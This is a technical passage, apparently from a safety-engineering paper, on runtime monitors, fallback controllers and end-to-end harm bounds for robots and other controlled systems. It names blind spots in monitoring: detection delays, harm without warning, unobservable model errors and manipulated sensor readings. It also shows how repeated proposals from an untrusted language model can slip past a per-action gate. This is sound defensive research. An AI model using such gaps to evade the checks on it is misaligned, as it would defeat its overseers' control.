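This substitution works only if the model lets the environment's distribution after each history vary independently of its distributions after other histories. Suppose a robot picks one of two bridges at random. According to the model, exactly one of them is icy, and an icy bridge throws the robot off with probability 10%. The chance of a fall is then 5% whichever bridge is icy, so the proof gives an ε of 5%. In reality both bridges are icy, so the chance is 10%, twice the bound. Yet no step of any run looks like a violation, because on either bridge the robot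 meets only conditions that one of the environments admitted by the model would also produce.

Kurečka and colleagues define their robust models with this independence. Such a model would have to include the case of two icy bridges, so the proof could guarantee only 10%.

### Between the violation and the switch

Choose a number of steps d. If the alarm comes within d steps of the violation, any harm before the switch must come within d + s steps of it. The exposure term is therefore at most

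P*(ν < ∞ and τ > ν + d) + P*(ν ≤ σ < ν + d + s).

The *miss term*, on the left, is the chance that the environment violates the model and the alarm takes more than d steps to go off. The *delay term* is the chance of harm within d + s steps of the violation.

Some work on change detection also treats a late alarm as no alarm. In *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022), a change detected after a set time-to-alert counts as missed. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) notes that the classical criteria concern average delay and don't directly require detection within a given window. For example, the best bet against the robot's headwind raises an alarm after about 141 steps on average, but by a standard approximation more than a third of its alarms come later than that, and about 2% come after more than 500 steps.

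A bound on the miss term requires a minimum violation size. The detection delay grows as the true probability gets closer to the band, so no single d works for all violations. Engineers can set a minimum by proving safety for a wider band than the monitor tests. If the proof covers success probabilities down to 0.60 and the monitor still tests for 0.65, every violation of the proof's assumption is at least 0.05 outside the tested band. However, this raises ε from 2.4% to 8.1%, and a steady wind at the new limit still takes about 556 steps to detect on average. The bound also requires the violation to last, because no monitor can reliably catch a single bad step.

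For the delay term, engineers need a bound on how fast harm can follow, which they can sometimes get from physics. The drifting drone with five metres of free space on every side can't hit anything for ten seconds, so the delay term is zero if the alarm and the switch take less time than that. The robot has no such protection. If its monitor starts afresh at cell 6 in the headwind, the monitor's wealth can't reach 20 in time to prevent a fall within the first 46 steps, when about four in five falls happen. At least 18 percentage points of the 23% chance of falling therefore belong to the exposure term.

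If the chance of harm after the violation is at most λ at each step, whatever has happened before, there is a simpler bound that doesn't use d:

exposure term ≤ λ × (average number of steps from the violation to the switch).

At each step, harm can occur under the main controller only if it is still in charge, and then with probability at most λ. The total probability of such harm is therefore at most λ times the average number of steps the main controller stays in charge. With λ at 0.0001 and the headwind's alarm times, this bound is 1.4%, compared with about 7% from splitting the term at the best possible d. But λ must cap the risk in every state, and the robot on cell 1 has a 45% chance of falling at the next step.

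Proved limits on delay can be far longer than average delays. Giacobbe and colleagues need 3,070 steps to guarantee an alarm with 95% probability. With that delay, the miss term would be 5% and, at the same λ, the delay term would be 31%.

### What the fallback has to withstand

The fallback often takes over because the model has turned out to be wrong, so a proof of φ can't depend on the same model being right. The fallback also has to start from wherever the main controller left the system. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated a drone that finds its position by camera and has to cross a road. If the camera fails, the drone must land, but not on the road. A planner that looked for a landing route only after the camera had failed landed the drone on the road.

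Their own planner computes two plans at every step, the normal one and a route to a safe landing area that doesn't need the camera. Both must begin with the same move, so the drone can always switch to the second plan if a fault appears at the next step. In the simulation, the drone slowed before the road and crossed only after the planner had found a route to a landing area on the other side. Keeping the second plan available makes φ zero however the camera fails, provided that the known equations of motion hold, the wind stays within a set limit and the other sensors give accurate readings.

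If a fallback works only from certain states, engineers can let σ be the first step at which the system leaves those states, instead of the first step at which harm occurs. The exposure term then grows, and the proof must show that the system stays in those states while the model is right. In return, φ no longer has to cover starting states from which nothing could save the system.

### Why α is missing

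The false-alarm level α limits needless stops, but it doesn't limit harm anywhere in the bound. An alarm before the violation is as probable in the substitute environment Q as in reality, and Q stays inside the model, so the chance of such an alarm is at most α. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies any α, however strict, yet it leaves the main controller in charge after every violation. Sinha and colleagues mention the opposite extreme, a monitor that always raises an alarm. It misses no violations, but the system never gets its work done.

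A stricter α makes the exposure term larger because the average delay of a betting monitor is roughly proportional to log(1/α). Lowering α from 5% to 0.1% makes the delay about 2.3 times as long.

A guarantee about false alarms is easy to mistake for one about misses, partly because papers use the same symbols for both. Kurečka and colleagues use α for the chance of a false alarm, but Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, use it for the chance of a miss, where a checking program lets a dangerous action through. Giacobbe and colleagues use δ for false alarms, while Sinha and colleagues use it for misses.

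Aircraft navigation standards set separate limits on the time-to-alert, the worst-case chance of a missed detection and the worst-case chance of a false alarm, according to *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021). *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on how aircraft receivers check satellite signals against one another, gives figures for one kind of landing approach. The chance that the position error exceeds its limit (35 metres vertically) without an alert within 6 seconds must be below 2 in 10 million per approach. A separate requirement limits the chance of a service interruption from any cause, including needless alerts, to 8 in a million per 15 seconds.

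Ruchkin and colleagues' statement that "false alarms are safe, but missed alarms are not" holds only if the fallback is safe. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. Its monitoring treated the extreme but real roll rates as faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. Harm from needless switches to the fallback counts toward φ, and α helps a little in bounding it. If the fallback fails with probability at most φ₀ after a false alarm, false alarms contribute at most α · φ₀ to φ.

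### An example in which delay dominates

Suppose a delivery vehicle's proof gives an ε of 0.0001 per mission and its fallback has a φ of 0.0001. Outside the model, the chance of harm is at most 0.0001 per step, and 67 steps pass on average between the violation and the switch. If a violation is certain to occur, the chance of harm is at most

0.0001 + 67 × 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0069.

The exposure term makes up 97% of the total. A proof ten times as strong would lower the bound only from 0.69% to 0.68%, while halving the 67 steps would lower it to 0.36%. Tightening α from 5% to 0.1% would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

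If a violation occurs in only one mission in a hundred, the exposure term falls to 0.0067% and the whole bound to 0.027%, but someone has to justify the one-in-a-hundred figure. The cap on off-model harm matters just as much. If it were 0.01 per step instead of 0.0001, the exposure term would be 67% when a violation is certain to occur. A model can't supply this cap, because the cap concerns what happens when the model is wrong.

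### From one mission to a thousand

Over many missions, the parts of the bound grow at different rates. The proof's ε is added once per mission, the exposure term once per violation, and φ once per switch to the fallback. If at most one violation occurs in the whole series and then persists, and the operator takes the vehicle out of service at the first alarm, the exposure term and φ are added only once. If a new violation occurs in every mission and the vehicle returns to work after each alarm, all three terms are added in every mission.

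| Missions | One violation, vehicle withdrawn at first alarm | A new violation in every mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| 10 | 0.78% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | over 100%, so no information |

These figures are simple sums, so they hold even if the missions influence one another. If the missions are independent, multiplying their chances of staying safe gives a failure bound of 50% instead of 69%, and 99.9% in the last row. With a single violation, the proof's own ε accounts for 94% of the bound after a thousand missions. A stronger proof would then help more than a faster monitor, although it hardly mattered for one mission.

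The operator must also decide what happens to the monitor's wealth between missions. If it restarts at 1 each time with α at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 missions can be as high as 99.4%. Carrying the wealth over keeps this chance at 5% for the whole series, but the wealth shrinks while the model is right. After 100 such steps with success probability 0.75, the wealth of the bet against a headwind has typically fallen to about 0.002, and it would need almost 300 extra steps to recover. The table assumes that the average stays at 67 steps, which requires a monitor that keeps capital in reserve, as the one by Giacobbe and colleagues does.

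### Published bounds with the same parts

The closest match is the end-to-end theorem of Sinha and colleagues. Their monitored assumption is that the error of a neural network's position estimate stays within a chosen limit. While it does, their planner keeps the system safe under every disturbance up to a known size, so ε is zero, and φ is zero because a fallback route always exists. The alarm must come no later than the first step at which the error exceeds the limit, which leaves no room for delay. Only a miss term remains, and the chance of harm is at most

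δ + 1/(k + 1) + D.

The monitor computes an anomaly score at each step and compares it with the scores at the onset of k recorded faults. It raises no alarm only if the current score is lower than nearly all of them. A new fault of the same kind scores that low with probability at most δ + 1/(k + 1), where the designer chooses δ. D measures how much the faults in operation differ from the recorded ones, and equals the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. Sinha and colleagues state that D can't be tightly bounded without further assumptions. D is zero if the mix of environments stays the same and the recorded faults come from runs with the same planner and a perfect monitor.

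The guarantee doesn't require a minimum violation size, but it requires recorded failures. Limiting the total risk to 1% takes at least 100 recorded failures, because with fewer the monitor would have to raise alarms constantly. Limiting it to 0.0001, the risk allotted to the proof in the example, would take 10,000.

Wan and colleagues add up errors over time. In their design, an untrusted program such as a language model proposes actions, and a gate checks each one before the system carries it out. The chance of harm is at most the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the gate's list of permitted actions contains a dangerous one, plus the remaining risk of the design-time certificate. That certificate includes the safety of the fallback, so φ is an input to the bound rather than a result. Since the check comes before the action, the bound has no delay term.

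They also show how errors can pile up within a single step. Suppose the gate tests each proposal separately and has a 5% chance of letting a dangerous one pass. If the tests are independent, a program that keeps proposing dangerous actions has a 40% chance of getting one through within 10 attempts and a 92% chance within 50. The gate therefore has to draw up the whole list of permitted actions first, with a limit on the chance that *any* of them is dangerous.

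Satellite navigation has the most developed method for adding up the chances of failure. Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2022), in *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, divide possible faults into those the receiver monitors and those it doesn't. For each monitored fault, they multiply the chance that the fault is present by the chance that it causes a dangerous error without a timely alert. For each unmonitored fault, they count its entire probability as risk. A world-model error that no monitor tests for would likewise count in full.

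The risk at one moment can be extended to a whole approach because a dangerous event, by definition, lasts at least as long as the time-to-alert. If checks are spaced that far apart, at least one of them falls during the event, so 25 checks are enough for a 150-second approach with a 6-second time-to-alert. The risk over the approach is therefore at most 25 times the risk at one moment, plus the probability of the unmonitored faults.

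Ruchkin and colleagues also prove an end-to-end bound with three summands, but theirs limits how far the reported confidence is, on average, from the true chance of safety. The summands are the chance that a run the model can't produce is safe anyway, the chance that a run of the model is safe although the assumptions fail, and the monitor's average calibration error. A monitor that correctly reports a 50% chance of disaster has no error by this measure. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) proposes several levels of guarantee for learned components and leaves combining them into one statistical statement to future work.

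### Where a per-step chance of model error could come from

Dalrymple and colleagues account for doubt about the model in a footnote, but without a monitor. They multiply the chances that the model is right at each of n steps to get (1 − η)^n, where η is the upper limit on the chance of an error at each step. This is valid if η holds whatever happened in earlier steps. If the dependence on earlier steps is unknown, only the weaker lower bound 1 − nη follows. For thirty steps with η = 1%, the first formula gives 74% and the second gives 70%.

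In the terms of the end-to-end bound, the footnote limits the chance that a violation happens at all and then treats every violation as harmful. With η at 0.0001 and a mission of 10,000 steps, the guarantee is a 37% chance of safety, so the chance of harm could be as high as 63%. Adding the delivery vehicle's monitor and fallback reduces this to

0.01% + 63% × 0.67% + 0.01% ≈ 0.44%.

The improvement comes entirely from the short delay and the low cap on off-model harm.

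The footnote assumes that we "have reason to believe" in some η but doesn't give the reason. A record of past errors could provide one. After N steps without an error, a standard calculation gives an upper limit of about 3/N at 95% confidence, so an η of 0.0001 would take about 30,000 error-free steps. But someone would have to recognize every error, and a single step outside the robot's band leaves almost no trace. Future steps would also have to resemble past ones. In satellite navigation, the system providers can supply fault rates and average fault durations, and *Advanced RAIM* calls determining such parameters the most critical part of the method.

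Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest learning a probability distribution over world models from data. This could give a probability that a model is wrong, but it wouldn't naturally give a separate probability for each step. If there is a 1% chance that the engineers mismeasured the floor's friction, the model is either wrong from the start or not at all, and the risk stays at 1% however long the robot walks. The formula would still hold, but it would put the risk after thirty steps at 26%. A constant rate per step is better suited to sudden changes, such as a part breaking, which can happen at any moment.

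A third source is a proof about two models. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) compares a detailed model with a simplified one that is easier to verify. It uses a limit on the probability that the two stop matching within one step, and multiplies the chances that they keep matching, as the footnote does. This limit can be calculated because both models are mathematical, but no such calculation is possible between the detailed model and the machine it describes.

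## Detection delay and harm that gives no warning

The exposure term in the end-to-end bound depends on how long the main controller stays in charge after a violation. Most of that time is usually detection delay, so a faster monitor would reduce exposure. But monitors can only be made so fast, and some kinds of harm produce no warning that a monitor could detect.

### The shortest possible delay

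In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) studied how quickly a monitor can react to a change. In the basic version of the problem, independent observations follow one known distribution up to an unknown moment and another known distribution afterwards. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, review the theory. Lorden required that if no change ever happens, the first false alarm comes after at least γ steps on average. He measured the delay pessimistically, as the average delay for the worst moment of change and the worst record before it. For large γ, no monitor can push this delay much below

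log γ / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. D is also the fastest rate at which a bettor's log-wealth can grow.

For the robot in the headwind, D is 0.0212, measured from the closest environment that the robust model admits. The limit on detection delay is then about 434 steps if false alarms may come once in 10,000 steps on average, and about 651 if they may come once in a million. A better algorithm can't beat these figures by much, but a better sensor might, because it could raise D by making each observation more informative.

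CUSUM, a simple procedure that Page proposed in 1954, reaches the limit. It adds up the log-likelihood ratios for a change and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. Lorden proved that CUSUM is nearly optimal for large γ, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal for every γ.

### Rare false alarms or none at all

Lorden's proof also gives a way to build a change detector from any test whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. The detector starts a new copy of the test at every step and raises an alarm as soon as any copy does. Its average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α, and its average delay is no longer than that of a single copy started at the moment of change.

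Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend this recipe to cases where nobody knows the exact distributions before or after the change. In betting terms, a new bettor arrives at every step with one unit of money, and the monitor adds up everyone's wealth. If all the bettors place the same bet and L is its payoff at the current step, the total changes by the rule

new total = L × (old total + 1).

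While the model is right, fair bets do not increase the bettors' total money on average. Bettors bring in one unit per step, so the expected total at the time of an alarm is at most the expected number of steps. If the alarm comes when the total reaches 1/α, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 1/α. This holds whenever the bets are fair, so it also holds for the robot's robust model.

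An e-detector was applied to the point differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms would be at least 1,000 games apart on average, which is more than ten regular seasons. The e-detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

A threshold of 20 thus limits a single bettor's chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, but for an e-detector it guarantees only an average of 20 steps before a false alarm. That is less than two crossings if the robot's moves succeed with probability 0.75, since a crossing then takes about 12 steps. An e-detector can still give a useful guarantee for a mission of known length. By the same argument, its chance of a false alarm within n steps is at most n divided by the threshold, so a mission of 500 steps needs a threshold of 10,000 to keep that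 chance at 5%.

An e-detector can also look for any change in distribution. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers the case where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class. Such a detector doesn't test whether a safety proof applies. It could detect a fall in the robot's success probability from 0.80 to 0.70, even though the proof still applies at 0.70. If the headwind has blown since the first step, the proof doesn't apply, but the detector has no change to find.

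### Why late violations take longer to detect

A limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm is the stricter guarantee. *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems* points out that it is equivalent to limiting the false-alarm probability for every possible moment of change at once. Under this limit, the detection delay grows with the time before the violation.

To see why, suppose that a monitor must usually detect the headwind within d steps, whenever it starts. Divide the first t steps into t/d windows of length d. While the model is right, the chances that the first alarm falls in each window add up to at most α, so in at least one window the chance is no more than αd/t. If the wind starts at the beginning of that window, the monitor needs enough evidence to usually raise an alarm there, while keeping the chance of doing so without the wind to at most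 αd/t. This takes roughly log(t/(αd))/D steps. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) proves that, under a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no procedure can keep its delay below the order of log t for all starting times t, even if it knows both distributions.

A single bettor who never restarts does far worse than that, because the headwind bet loses about 6% of its wealth per step while the robot succeeds with probability 0.75. The monitor by Giacobbe and colleagues avoids these losses by restarting with new bettors, which it funds from initial capital held in reserve. In one of their schedules, the bettor funded after j earlier ones receives 6/(π²(j + 1)²) of the capital. These shares add up to 1, so the bettors' combined wealth is that of one fair bettor, and the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm still holds.

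The table compares approximate delays for the headwind, calculated from the average growth of the bettor who starts with it.

| Method | False alarms | Wind from the first step | Wind after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bettor, never restarted | at most 5% ever | 141 steps | 29,600 steps |
| New bettor every 100 steps, sharing one unit | at most 5% ever | 165 steps | 600 steps |
| New bettor every step, each with a full unit, threshold 10,000 | at least 10,000 steps apart on average | 434 steps | 434 steps |

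The late bettor in the second row starts with only 0.006% of the capital and needs about 459 steps to make up for it. With a new bettor at every step, the same schedule would leave late bettors far less and nearly double the number of steps. Liu and colleagues choose shares that shrink more slowly. Their monitor restarts at every step but loses only log t plus a much smaller term in log-wealth. In their experiments with synthetic data and corrupted images, when a change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, the monitor detected it two to five times as fast as earlier monitors of the same type. *High Probability Latency Sequential Change Detection over an Unknown Finite Horizon* (2024) instead leaves the evidence unchanged and raises the threshold with the logarithm of time.

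The growth disappears if engineers know how likely a violation is to start at each step. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) shows that when this probability is a constant ρ, the optimal rule is to raise an alarm once a violation has probably started, given the record so far. For small ρ, this is almost the same as running an e-detector with the threshold (1 − α)/(αρ). If α is 5% and ρ is 0.0001, the threshold is 190,000. The threshold is proportional to the average wait for a violation, 1/ρ steps, so engineers must know ρ to set it.

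For a system that runs for years, guaranteeing an average time between false alarms is often more sensible. A growing detection delay directly increases the exposure term, while false alarms affect safety only through the fallback. If the robot can brake, check the floor and continue, an occasional needless stop does little damage.

### Harm without precursors

Detection delay matters only if the monitor has something to detect before the harm. Suppose a vehicle's axle can break without earlier vibration or noise. The model gives this a probability of 0.0000001 per step, but a manufacturing flaw has raised the true probability to 0.0001. The rest of the vehicle behaves as the model predicts, so its records look the same with or without the flaw until the axle breaks.

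No test with false-alarm level α can then raise an alarm before the first break with a probability above α. Take any record of n steps without a break, and let w be the probability of its other contents, which is the same in both cases. The record's probability is (1 − 0.0001)^n · w in reality and (1 − 0.0000001)^n · w in the model. The first number is smaller, so every record without a break is *less* likely in reality than in the model. Now add up the probabilities of all the records on which the test raises its first alarm before a break. With τ for the alarm time and σ for the harm time,

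P*(τ < σ) ≤ P(τ < σ) ≤ P(τ < ∞) ≤ α,

where P* is the real environment and P the model.

The proof holds for any test, whether it uses bets, scores or a neural network, and however wrong the model is. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of a break is 0.1% under the model, but the real chance is 63%. A monitor with α at 5% can give a warning in at most 5% of runs, so the axle breaks without warning in at least 58%. Each step without a break is slight evidence for the model.

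The first break, in contrast, is strong evidence. It is 1,000 times as likely in reality as in the model, so the best bet multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1,000. A monitor with a threshold of 20 would raise the alarm at that moment if the break came within about the first 39,000 steps. This is too late for that vehicle, but if a whole fleet shares the monitor, the operator can stop the others. To warn the first vehicle, engineers would have to make a precursor observable, for example by adding a sensor that detects cracks.

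### How much evidence has to come before the harm

The same proof works when the precursors are weak. If every record before the harm is at most K times as likely in reality as in some environment the model admits, the chance of an alarm before the harm is at most Kα. Sudden harm is the case K = 1. With α at 5%, a monitor can warn in 90% of runs only if some records before the harm are at least 18 times as likely in reality as in the model. A smaller α requires stronger precursors.

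Several studies have measured whether alarms come early enough for robots controlled by neural networks that turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compared alarm times with the start of each failure, as labelled by a language model. On average, the monitor it proposes raised its alarm slightly before the failure began. A rival monitor was late on average in three of four settings, in one by 27% of the run's length. These averages exclude failures that the monitors missed.

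*RESCUE* (2026) examines whether an alarm comes early enough for stopping to save anything. For one robot controller, even alarms raised at random times came too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, and in one setting a learned monitor's timing was no better than random. Another monitor had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but acting on its alarms was still estimated to do more harm than good. All 262 failures in the corpus were runs that reached a limit of 220 steps, so the harm was wasted time rather than damage. Even so, the results show that a low false-alarm rate is weak evidence that an alarm is useful.

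### About one fall per alarm

The robot on its line of cells has to slip several times before it falls, but these slips are too few to give reliable warning. In the headwind, a trip lasts about 32 steps and the alarm takes about 141, so a monitor that carries its wealth over from trip to trip needs between four and five trips to raise the alarm. Since 23% of trips end in a fall, the operator should expect about one fall before then. Lowering α from 5% to 0.1% raises this to about 2.3 falls.

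A monitor that starts each trip with a wealth of 1 can miss the fall entirely. If the robot slides straight from cell 6 to the drop, six slips raise the wealth only to

(0.45/0.35)^6 ≈ 4.5,

far below the threshold of 20. At cell 1, the last point where braking would help, the wealth is only 3.5.

Starting the robot at least 13 cells from the drop fixes this, because the alarm then always comes by the time the robot reaches cell 1. A slip multiplies the wealth by about 1.286, and a slip and a forward step together multiply it by 1.088, so a detour on the way to the drop can only increase it. The wealth is therefore at least 1.286^k when the robot is k cells behind its starting point. At 12 cells behind, that is about 20.4, which is enough to trigger the alarm.

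This argument uses no probabilities for the wind, so it holds whether the wind is steady, comes in gusts or makes every move fail. If the fallback controls the next step, the exposure term for this kind of fall is zero.

Some of the benefit comes from the distance alone. Moving the start from cell 6 to cell 13, with the goal still six cells ahead, lowers the chance of a fall in the headwind from 23% to 5.3% without any monitor. The monitor and the fallback then prevent the remaining falls.

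### What the guarantee still assumes

The monitor needs the robot's true position. If wheel sensors count a slip as a forward step, the wealth falls while the robot approaches the drop. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) makes a similar point about monitors of communication networks. Existing guarantees allow for random errors in a monitor's readings, but an attacker who controls those readings can make the guarantees fail altogether.

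The robot must also move at most one cell per step. If a gust carried it from cell 5 straight into the drop, which is impossible in the model, the monitor would raise an alarm immediately, but the robot would already have fallen. The fallback must also work from cell 1 in any wind. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that one sensing or timing fault can disable both a safety check and its fallback.

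Finally, the bettor must have a full unit of wealth at cell 13 or beyond. It does if the monitor restarts on each trip, but α then limits false alarms per trip. If wealth carries over from earlier trips, twelve slips may not be enough. An e-detector avoids this by adding a full unit at every step, but with a threshold of 10,000, the robot would have to start 38 cells from the drop.

### A fence does the same job

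A *geofence* is an alarm that goes off when the robot enters a forbidden zone. With the zone at cell 1, the alarm also goes off before every fall, whatever the wind. The geofence needs the same true readings, speed limit and working fallback, but no bets or world model.

The model is useful only for bounding how often the fence raises a false alarm. In the worst environment the model allows, the probability that the robot ever reaches cell 1 from cell x is at most (0.35/0.65)^(x − 1), which is 4.5% from cell 6. The table shows how far from the drop the robot must start for an alarm to precede every fall and for the probability of a false alarm to be at most α per trip.

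| α | Headwind bet | Fence at cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 cells | 6 cells |
| 1% | 20 cells | 9 cells |
| 0.1% | 29 cells | 13 cells |

The fence needs less than half the distance because it is closely related to the bet on the robot's safety certificate. That bet multiplies the wealth by 1.857 for every cell the robot moves towards the drop, the most that any fair bet can guarantee for every path. But it loses money on average in the headwind, since the robot still moves forward more often than back. The headwind bet gives less protection near the drop but can detect the wind elsewhere. On a long line, it would eventually raise an alarm with the robot far from any edge, where the fence would do nothing. That alarm is valuable if the same wind threatens something that no fence covers.

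### Sizing the margin

The calculation for the robot gives a general design rule. Let ℓ be the smallest amount of log-wealth that the monitor gains for each cell the robot moves towards the danger, and let s be the switching time in steps. At one cell per step, the starting distance must be at least

log(1/α)/ℓ, rounded up, + s.

For the headwind bet, ℓ is 0.251, which gives 12 + 1 = 13 cells. If the fallback needs five steps to take control, the robot must start at cell 17. The rule works only if detours can't lower the monitor's wealth. Otherwise, the robot could wander until that wealth was low and then slide to the drop.

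A monitor that checks the state directly doesn't need time to accumulate evidence, so its detection delay is just its reaction time. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) bounds this delay for a monitor that checks whether a robot's software components are connected as specified. The monitor reports a persistent fault within the time the system needs to reflect the fault, plus the longest gap between samples, plus the time to report the result. The sampling gap includes a five-second cycle. A drone drifting at half a metre per second would need 2.5 metres of free space for that cycle alone.

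*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) bases a safety margin on reaction time. At each reading, its controller calculates how much longer the current certificate will remain valid. It switches to the fallback if that time is no longer than the interval to the next reading, because the next reading might come too late. Engineers must prove in advance that the fallback is safe when started from any state where this switch can happen. The proof assumes that the switch is instantaneous, so a real system would need a larger margin. The margin also includes no time for gathering evidence, because the controller reads the danger directly from the state instead of inferring it from a series of surprises.

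Engineers often can't choose the distance, so they have to use the rule in reverse and find the threshold from the distance they have. *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) treats the corresponding problem in change detection by fixing the required delay first and then making false alarms as rare as possible. If the robot has to start at cell 6, the headwind bet can guarantee an alarm before every fall only if engineers lower the threshold from 20 to 3.5. This raises the limit on false alarms from 5% to 28% per trip, compared with 4.5% for the fence.

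## Model errors that affect safety but not the observations

An axle that breaks without warning shows up in the vehicle's records afterward, but some model errors never leave a trace. Two environments are *observationally equivalent* if every possible record of observations has the same probability in both. Such environments can still differ in how much harm they cause.

### A limit on every monitor

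Let P* be the real environment and P an equivalent one that the world model admits, with the same policy running in both. The monitor has only the record to go on, so for every n there is a fixed set Aₙ of records that lead to an alarm within n steps. Equivalent environments give this set the same probability:

P*(τ ≤ n) = P*(record in Aₙ) = P(record in Aₙ) = P(τ ≤ n) ≤ α.

This holds for every n, so the chance of ever raising an alarm in the real environment is also at most α. Randomizing the monitor doesn't help, because its random choices have the same distribution in both environments. More data doesn't help either, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observations in the two environments is zero, so no bet on them can make money in one environment without making money in the other. If harm occurs in reality with probability h, it occurs without an earlier alarm with probability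 at least h − α.

Suppose a steel tank has a pressure gauge but nothing that measures the thickness of its wall. The wall starts at 10 mm and bursts when it has thinned to 4 mm. The model allows corrosion of up to 0.1 mm a year, so the tank would last at least 60 years, and a proof for a service life of 20 years gives an ε of zero. In reality the wall loses 0.5 mm a year, and the tank bursts after 12 years. The pressure depends on the pumps and on demand, not on the wall, so both corrosion rates predict the same readings until the burst. The limit α on false alarms applies to the whole record up to the burst, which is about 105,000 readings for an hourly gauge. With α at 5%, at least 95% of such tanks therefore burst without warning.

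Unlike the axle, which breaks without a precursor, the wall thins steadily for 12 years before it bursts, but no sensor measures the thinning. If the thin wall instead leaked a poisonous gas too slowly to affect the pressure, the records would stay equivalent even after the harm.

A similar accident happened in 2010 at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington. The CSB (2016), the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, reports that a forty-year-old heat exchanger ruptured and killed seven workers after hot hydrogen had cracked its carbon steel over the years. According to the CSB's safety alert, refineries predict this damage with "Nelson curves", which divide operating conditions into safe and unsafe regions. The exchanger cracked under conditions that the curve classed as safe, so a monitor that compared the operating conditions with the curve would not have raised an alarm.

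### When the record contains the harm

Now suppose that the policy is fixed and the record always shows whether harm has occurred. Harm is then just a set H of records, and equivalent environments must agree on its probability:

P*(σ < ∞) = P*(H) = P(H) ≤ ε.

The proved bound therefore holds in reality even if the model is wrong about everything the sensors miss. For the robot on its line of cells, it doesn't matter whether wind or oil causes the slips, as long as the record contains the true cell numbers and the model gives them the right probabilities. Any error that changes the chance of harm also changes the probability of some record, so a monitor has something to detect.

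The observation that reveals the model error may be the harm itself. The pressure gauge records a burst, so tanks with different corrosion rates are not observationally equivalent over their whole lives. As with the axle, this warning comes too late for the tank that burst and can only help protect other tanks.

For other kinds of harm, the recorded observations can never show whether the harm occurred. Dalrymple and colleagues note in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics isn't enough for safety. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans, for example, depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physics alone. They propose inferring such facts from data, while allowing cautiously for uncertainty. They also want specifications to be able to define harm through unobserved variables, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. When harm is defined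 this way, a monitor can only watch for something observable that tends to accompany it.

### Which hidden quantities a monitor can recover

Control engineers call a system *observable* if its outputs over a period of time determine its state. The tank is not observable, because every wall thickness above 4 mm fits every series of pressures. But a monitor rarely needs the whole state. *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (2025), which cites Hermann and Krener (1977) for conditions for full observability, defines a weaker property. A quantity is *functionally observable* if two different values of it can't produce the same outputs. In a long corridor, a drone with a sideways-pointing range finder can determine its distance from the wall but not its position along the corridor.

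Unmeasured disturbances make it harder to recover a hidden quantity from the observations, a problem that *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) addresses. Suppose a thin wall bulges slightly, which lowers the pressure. A small drop in the inflow would also lower the pressure, so without measuring the inflow, we still can't infer the wall's thickness from the pressure.

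This theory lets engineers find some blind spots at the design stage. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022), for example, shows how to determine which variables of a network a given set of sensors can reveal. But the analysis relies on a model of how the variables influence one another. If that model omits corrosion, the analysis won't identify the wall as something the gauge misses.

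### Places the system has not been

Other errors go undetected because they concern situations that the system hasn't entered yet. *Informativity for Data-driven Prediction* (2026) gives a small example. A system with two hidden state variables has received the input 0 and produced the output 0. If both variables started at 0, the next output will also be 0. If the first started at 1, the next output will be 1. The input and output so far are consistent with both cases.

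Suppose cells 1 to 3 of the robot's line are icy, and forward moves there succeed with probability only 0.2. Everywhere else they succeed with probability 0.65, which the model allows. The robot falls in 13% of trips instead of the proved 2.4%. In 85% of trips it never reaches the ice, and its records before it reaches the ice are exactly as probable as in the model.

Once the robot has slid onto cell 3, two more slips take it to cell 1. A fair bet can multiply the bettor's wealth by at most 1/0.35 on each slip, so even a bettor who staked everything on slips would turn a wealth of 1 into only 8.2 by then, well short of the 20 that triggers an alarm. Unlike the tank's wall, the ice produces evidence while the robot is on it. But the best bet needs about seven steps on the ice, on average, to reach 20, and a straight slide from cell 3 to the drop takes three.

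### Actions that nobody has tried

A record doesn't show what would have happened if the system had acted differently. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) consider simulations of real processes, such as a patient's physiology. They restate a standard theorem from causal inference, the study of what data can reveal about the effects of actions: without further assumptions, even infinitely many records don't determine what a sequence of actions would lead to, unless the people or machines in the data always took that sequence.

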